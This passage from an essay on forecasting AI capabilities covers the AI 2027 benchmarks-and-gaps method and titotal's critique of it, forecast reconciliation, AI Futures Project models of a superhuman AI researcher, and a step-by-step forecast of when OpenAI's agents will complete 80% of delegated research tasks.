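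Neither model lists the tasks that make up the first 20% or the last, so nobody can test an AI on "forty percent of tasks", which is just a point on an assumed curve. The width of the curve is also a guess. The 34 months become 17 if full automation takes only 100 times as much compute as 20% automation, and 51 if it takes a million times as much. These models are useful for working out how automation would feed back into progress, but they contain very little bottom-up evidence.

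### Extending a benchmark and adding the gaps

The forecast published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 did name the obstacles. It estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the coding work of the company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods, "benchmarks and gaps", began by estimating when AI would saturate RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems. It then added time for each way in which the real job is harder:

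| Gap | What AI still has to manage |
|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take people much longer |
| Engineering complexity | Very large bodies of existing code |
| Feedback loops | Work without ready-made tests |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that affect each other |
| Specialisation | Skills particular to leading AI companies |
| Cost and speed | Working faster and more cheaply than people |
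| Other | Anything the list has missed |

This is a sensible way to use a benchmark that measures only part of a job. A critic who thinks the date is too early can point to a particular gap and give a longer estimate for it.

Adding up the median times for each gap doesn't give the median time to close them all, though. Suppose each of the seven takes a median of 6 months, with an 80% chance of between 2 and 18. The medians add up to 42 months. But a gap can run over its median by much more than it can come in under it, so if the gaps are independent and developers close them in sequence, the median total is about 55 months. If developers can work on all seven at once, the total is the time taken by the slowest, and the median falls to about 18 months. Whether AI companies close the gaps in sequence or in parallel affects the total more than any single estimate on the list.

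The model's output was December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed extra time for mistakes in the model.

#### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast. Much of it concerned the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, all the later ones together fit into a fixed period:

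d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day. So measurements of what AI can do now barely affect when the curve shoots up.

titotal also asked what would cause such growth. On the forecast's median settings, the horizon would eventually go from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. A model that succeeds on perhaps 40% of the longer tasks would have a successor five weeks later that succeeds on 80%. Compute, data and staff hardly change in five weeks, and the forecast accounts for research done by AI in a separate step, so titotal suspected that it was counting some of the same acceleration twice.

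Another objection was that the forecast implied implausibly slow progress a few years earlier, because it had the pace of progress growing exponentially as AI improved. One reader suggested adding a constant human contribution to a growing AI contribution. Going back in time, the AI contribution then shrinks to almost nothing, but the human contribution stays the same.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes in their work. They did not think the critique overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they challenged others to produce a better forecast. Lifland agreed that many of the inputs had little data behind them and that so much freedom in the model was a reason to distrust its results. But he argued that nobody could forecast something this complicated just by extending straight lines.

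titotal was right about the curve. Some of its defenders treated the forecast as a check that a 2027 date did not contradict known trends, which is a fair use for it, but passing such a check is weak evidence for the date. The team's replacement model, released at the end of 2025, put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later. Most of that change came from better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and it was larger than the change from all the new evidence of the year.

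### From an index to a score

A forecaster can predict a model's score on a particular benchmark by first predicting a broad measure of ability and then estimating the score from it. In 2025 Govind Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting scores by backtesting them on 38 language models. Some methods predicted scores directly from release date or compute, while others first predicted an intermediate measure of general ability. To forecast the scores of leading models, they used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of chatbots, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark score.

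Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. They warned that this might be too conservative, because it left out the gains from letting models think for longer. But the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was about 6 points too high. It was almost identical to the 88% median in the survey of 421 people.

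Converting an index forecast into a benchmark score can magnify the forecast's error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ECI score of a record-setting model on 1 January 2027 extends about 5 points either side of the central estimate. Suppose a forecaster expects that model to score 50% on some benchmark. If scores rise as steeply with ECI as they do on ARC-AGI, an error of up to 5 points in either direction means the score could be anywhere from 26% to 74%. If they rise as gently as on WeirdML, the range is 40% to 60%. Neither range allows for the chance that AI will improve faster on the benchmark than on the index, as happened on FrontierMath's Tier 4.

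### Making totals and parts agree

*Forecast reconciliation* is a statistical procedure for combining a forecast of a total with forecasts of its parts. For example, an electricity company may forecast demand for the whole country and for each region, and the regional forecasts may not add up to the national one. Reconciliation adjusts all the forecasts so that they add up, changing the least certain ones most.

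For example, suppose an index is the average of a coding score and a judgement score. A forecaster predicts 80 for the index by extending its trend, but 85 for coding and 55 for judgement by looking at each separately. The two parts average 70, so the forecasts conflict. If the errors are independent, the adjustments depend on the typical errors as follows:

| | Typical error | First forecast | Reconciled |
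|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 4 | 80 | 78.0 |
| Coding | 5 | 85 | 86.6 |
| Judgement | 15 | 55 | 69.3 |

The judgement forecast moves 14 points because the forecaster was unsure of it and gave it a typical error of 15. If that error were 5, the forecast would rise only to 59.4, and the index would fall to 74.4. The procedure requires forecasters to state how reliable each piece of evidence is, which top-down and bottom-up forecasters often fail to do when they argue with each other.

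Reconciliation has a serious limitation for AI because it needs a known formula for the total, and a job with a bottleneck is not an average of its tasks. If judgement limits the whole job, raising the forecast for judgement to fit a strong index trend hides the bottleneck. Reconciliation suits benchmark averages and could suit revenue, where the parts do add up.

AI forecasters mostly reconcile the two methods by judgement. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave late 2030 for Automated Coder, but he set his own median at mid-2032, partly because he thought a shortage of data could slow progress. In August 2026, Halstead's model gave a 70% chance by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because the model seemed overconfident.

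### AI Futures Project's model

The model that replaced the *AI 2027* forecast has three stages. AI first automates coding. Its research taste then improves until it matches the best human researcher's. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the model estimates how fast AI improves from there. The model's main input, effective compute, is top-down, but its treatment of coding and research taste as separate skills that improve at their own rates is bottom-up.

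For the first stage, the original version extended METR's time-horizon trend to a length that the forecasters thought would be enough to replace a company's programmers. It allowed for slower growth in compute, faster research as AI helped, and doublings of the time horizon that become easier or harder. According to METR's note on the limits of time horizons, changing only the assumption about doublings can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

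A simplified version shows why. Take an 80% horizon of one hour at the end of 2025. At that time Kokotajlo thought Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of 3 working years and put the doubling time at 5.5 months. As AI Futures Project reported in April, Kokotajlo then cut the requirement to 1 year, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive, and the doubling time to 4 months. The table leaves out everything else in the model:

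| Each doubling takes | 3 years needed, 5.5-month doubling | 1 year needed, 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | Spring 2029 | Spring 2028 |
| The same time | Autumn 2031 | Summer 2029 |
| 10% more time than the last | Summer 2036 | Early 2032 |

With April's inputs, the dates span about 4 years instead of 7, because fewer doublings remain and the doubling time starts out shorter. The curvature matters less as AI approaches the requirement, but it still shifts the date more than any other single argument in the table. The time-horizon data can't determine the curvature, as the three curves in the section on time horizons showed.

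In August, partly for this reason, the team added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on coding uplift and the other on company revenue. It is easier to say how much faster AI would have to make programmers than how long a task it would have to finish.

### Six forecasts of a superhuman researcher

In November, Lifland and colleagues concentrated on the end of the second stage, which they call the Superhuman AI Researcher. They set aside part of their model's complexity and tried several simpler extrapolations:

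| Method | What it extends | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Taste, at the recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | How much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each ECI point on software research | July or December 2027 |
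| Davidson's toy model | Software that keeps improving itself | 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate for Anthropic | February 2027 |

The first three of these are probably too late, because they ignore any further speed-up from automation. Others could be too early. The labour-uplift method uses what staff say about themselves, which may be too optimistic, and Davidson's toy model applies only if better software can keep accelerating progress without more chips.

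Five of the six methods give a date in 2027, but their agreement is weaker than it looks because the forecasts share much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report on Anthropic the biggest single source of their update. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so those two also share their structure. The uplift-per-ECI method gives December if staff accurately report their own uplift, and the labour-uplift method extends those same reports.

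Averaging the methods reduces error less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each of the six methods has a typical error of 12 months. If the errors were independent, the average would have a typical error of 4.9 months. If they have a correlation of 0.7, which seems plausible for methods that draw so heavily on one company, the average has a typical error of 10.4 months, about what 1.3 independent methods would give.

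#### What the filter does

The filtered model gives the earliest date. Lifland and colleagues simulated many possible futures and kept only those in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Very few of the August simulations had reached that speed. The filter therefore kept futures in which AI was already very good at research, so most of them reach a superhuman researcher soon.

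Filtering like this treats the 1.7 as correct. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a world with a speed-up that large, thinks METR would report it half the time in such a world, and thinks METR would report it by mistake 10% of the time in a slower one. After reading the report, the forecaster should give the fast world a chance of

(0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 17%

That is more than four times the original chance, but far short of certainty. The 10% and the 50% are illustrative. Other evidence also pointed to a speed-up, though METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also tried keeping only futures with a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November. This gave later dates because those two values implied slower growth than most of the futures that passed the first filter.

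Measurements from outside Anthropic's surveys would help more than a seventh extrapolation from them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of such a measurement, in which people were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took the full eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

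Anthropic's surveys had shown coding uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, or by a factor of 1.9 every four months. The pilot therefore somewhat supports the pace that staff reported, using a method that doesn't depend on their impressions. It doesn't measure the level of uplift, because nobody in it worked without AI, and a single task is a narrow basis for estimating a growth rate.

#### From research to everything else

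Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. This would require a disputed second step, in which AI's abilities spread from AI research to other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report bears only on the first step. Tadepalli initially accepted the report's findings almost entirely but later became less comfortable with that position.

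To illustrate the objection, a forecaster who sees a 70% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027, and a 70% chance that its abilities would then spread to nearly every other field before the year ends, would put the chance of both at 49%, in the middle of the published range. Another who agrees about the first step but gives the second a 20% chance would arrive at 14%. METR's report could persuade both forecasters to raise their estimate for the first step, but neither would learn anything about the second.

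### A combined forecast, step by step

OpenAI's delegated tasks make a good test for a combined forecast because the company has measured them twice and will probably do so again. The question is when its agents will complete, without human help, 80% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, as judged by OpenAI's own method. They completed 23% in March and 46% in October.

Reaching 80% success would make a real difference to researchers. METR notes that converting a time horizon into a speed-up requires knowing how long people spend on prompting, waiting and checking. For example, a person might spend half an hour instructing an agent and checking its work on a task that takes three hours by hand, then do the whole task by hand if the agent fails. The task would take 2.1 hours on average at 46% success and 1.1 hours at 80%. If instructing and checking took an hour and a half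 instead, using the agent would be slightly slower than working by hand at 46% success, but would save 30% of the time at 80%.

#### Reading the answer off the index

Both earlier estimates of the best models' 80% horizon, Naam's 26.7 hours and the lower 7 to 10 hours, are well above four hours, so on this reading agents have already passed 80%.

A METR-style curve with a 50% horizon of 40 hours predicts 91% success on tasks that take 2.8 hours, the middle of the range, but the agents' success rate was 46%. Some of the delegated tasks may be impossible or badly described, as an index-based forecaster could argue, but the question is about the tasks that researchers actually delegate.

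#### Extending the tasks' own trend

As calculated earlier, extending the trend in the log-odds of the agents' success rate gives a success rate of 80% in August 2027. The log-odds rose by 0.15 a month between March and October, and at 80% they would be 1.55 higher than in October.

The forecast date depends on which measure the forecaster chooses to extend. The 50% horizon fitted to OpenAI's two length bands doubled about every 5 months. If that continues and the October curve keeps its shape, agents will reach 80% in March 2028. Extending the fitted 80% horizon instead, which hardly moved, puts the date in the 2030s.

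The slow growth in the 80% horizon deserves little weight. METR explains that its two-parameter curve doesn't fit the top and bottom separately, so better results on tasks near the bottom of the curve can lower the 80% horizon. OpenAI's agents improved relatively more on the longer band of tasks, which flattened the curve and held the 80% horizon down. A forecaster can treat the slow growth as a warning about reliability, but should check results on short tasks before extrapolating from it.

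#### Level from the tasks, pace from the aggregate

A combined forecast uses each kind of evidence for what it measures best. On ErnestScribbler's estimates, an error in METR's doubling time would change a 14-month forecast by about six weeks at most, while an error in the level could change it by more than four months. So it makes sense to take the level from OpenAI's own tasks and the pace from METR's longer record:

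1. Naam's comparison puts OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes.
2. Agents will complete 80% of two-to-four-hour tasks when that horizon reaches about 2.8 hours, or 170 minutes.
3. Going from 12 to 170 minutes is a 14-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings.
4. At 3.6 months each, 3.8 doublings take about 14 months from October, which gives December 2027.

The fourth step assumes that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons. METR finds that the two trends are very similar on its own tasks. It is less clear whether that holds for OpenAI's tasks, given how little the fitted 80% figure changed.

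The first step is the weakest, and there are at least two other ways to get a starting point. One is to use the 16 minutes from the curve through OpenAI's two bands. The other is to divide the 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes by the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon in METR's tests. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. That is a ratio of 5.5, which would put OpenAI's 80% horizon at 24 minutes.

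| Starting 80% horizon | Doublings needed | 3-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling | 5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 3.8 | October 2027 | December 2027 | May 2028 |
| 16 minutes | 3.4 | August 2027 | October 2027 | March 2028 |
| 24 minutes | 2.8 | June 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |

With the highest starting point, the combined forecast gives the same month as the tasks' own log-odds trend. The two are calculated slightly differently, but both use October's data, so they are far from independent.

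#### How wide the forecast should be

The starting point may be even less certain than the table shows. If difficulty rises as little between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks in OpenAI's set as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's, a tiny improvement could move the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30. The remaining 2.5 doublings would then take only nine months, though they would be harder to achieve than the increase to 30 minutes.

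If no one can do 15% of the delegated tasks, agents need to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Extending the log-odds trend on the possible tasks alone moves the forecast from August 2027 to February 2028. If 20% of the tasks are impossible, agents can never exceed 80%. A shift towards harder tasks of the same length could also hold the success rate down for years.

Taking 14 months as the centre, a reasonable spread is a factor of 1.5 either way, giving a two-thirds chance of a date between late July 2027 and mid-July 2028 if nothing blocks progress altogether. Allowing a 15% chance that impossible tasks or a changing mix keep the rate below 80% indefinitely, the full forecast is:

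| Chance | Agents reach 80% by |
|---|---|
| 10% | Early July 2027 |
| 50% | End of January 2028 |
| 80% | End of 2028 |

The factor of 1.5 and the 15% are judgements. The inputs in the table cover a narrower range, but they are all based on the assumption that METR's pace applies to OpenAI's tasks, and the evidence for that is two measurements seven months apart.

#### What would change it

If OpenAI publishes figures for April 2027, the different readings predict the following success rates:

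| Reading | April 2027 | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Level from the index | Above 90% | Already |
| Tasks' own log-odds trend | 68% | August 2027 |
| Level from the tasks, pace from METR | 62–65% | October–December 2027 |
| Own trend, with 15% of tasks impossible | 65% | February 2028 |

A result near 50% would be evidence against every row. A result of 65% would rule out the index reading but could hardly distinguish between the others. With a thousand tasks, the sampling error would be only about 1.5 percentage points, but a small shift in what researchers delegate could easily change the rate by more than that.

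Two other observations would be more useful. If OpenAI published success rates for tasks under half an hour, forecasters could check whether the 80% horizon is 12 minutes. A rate of 95% on 15-minute tasks would mean that the true curve is steeper and agents will pass 80% on the longer tasks sooner. Researchers could also redo a random sample of the tasks that agents failed. If the researchers mostly failed too, the index would be a roughly accurate measure of the agents' ability, and the delegated tasks would be a poor test of it.

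The forecast also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents now succeed almost 80% of the time at monitoring training runs. On serving code, Udinmwen reports that they fail 75% of the time. To reach 80% success there, they need to gain about 2.5 in log-odds, which would take 16 or 17 months at 0.15 a month. A forecast for one kind of work should therefore start from the agents' success rate on that work.

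### Working rules

Trends are the best starting point for forecasting the same measure about a year ahead, as long as the measure still has room to rise. Extending the ECI trend worked well in 2026. But when a test has too few hard tasks, the result starts to depend on the method of analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the newest models' horizons more than older models' and so made growth look too fast.

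Forecasters need to choose the slope at least as carefully as the method, as Cotra's low forecast for the end of 2026 showed. They can publish the results for both the long-run and the recent slope and say how much weight each deserves.

Testing models on a small sample of real work is a better guide to how well they do that work than a precise index score is. In both OpenAI's delegated tasks and Hong's tests, models did worse than their index scores suggested.

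When a task has been measured only two or three times, a forecaster should estimate its pace of progress mostly from a broader trend. The two OpenAI measurements, for example, fit dates from August 2027 to the 2030s, depending on what the forecaster extends. As measurements accumulate, the forecaster should rely more on the task's own trend, and should do so sooner if that trend clearly departs from the aggregate.

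Forecasters who identify an obstacle also need to estimate how long it will last. Patel was right that models learn poorly on the job, but still had to bring the forecast date forward by years. If nobody can estimate how fast an obstacle is shrinking, it is more honest to give a wide range of delays than to give a single date or assume the obstacle is permanent.

Neither method deserves much confidence when scores have barely moved and there is no track record for anything similar. In 2021, the trend-based and professional forecasts for the MATH benchmark were both far too low. The spread of abilities from automated AI research to other fields is even harder to forecast, because nobody has observed it. Forecasters can still give probabilities for such questions, but these should be spread widely enough to allow for surprises in either direction.
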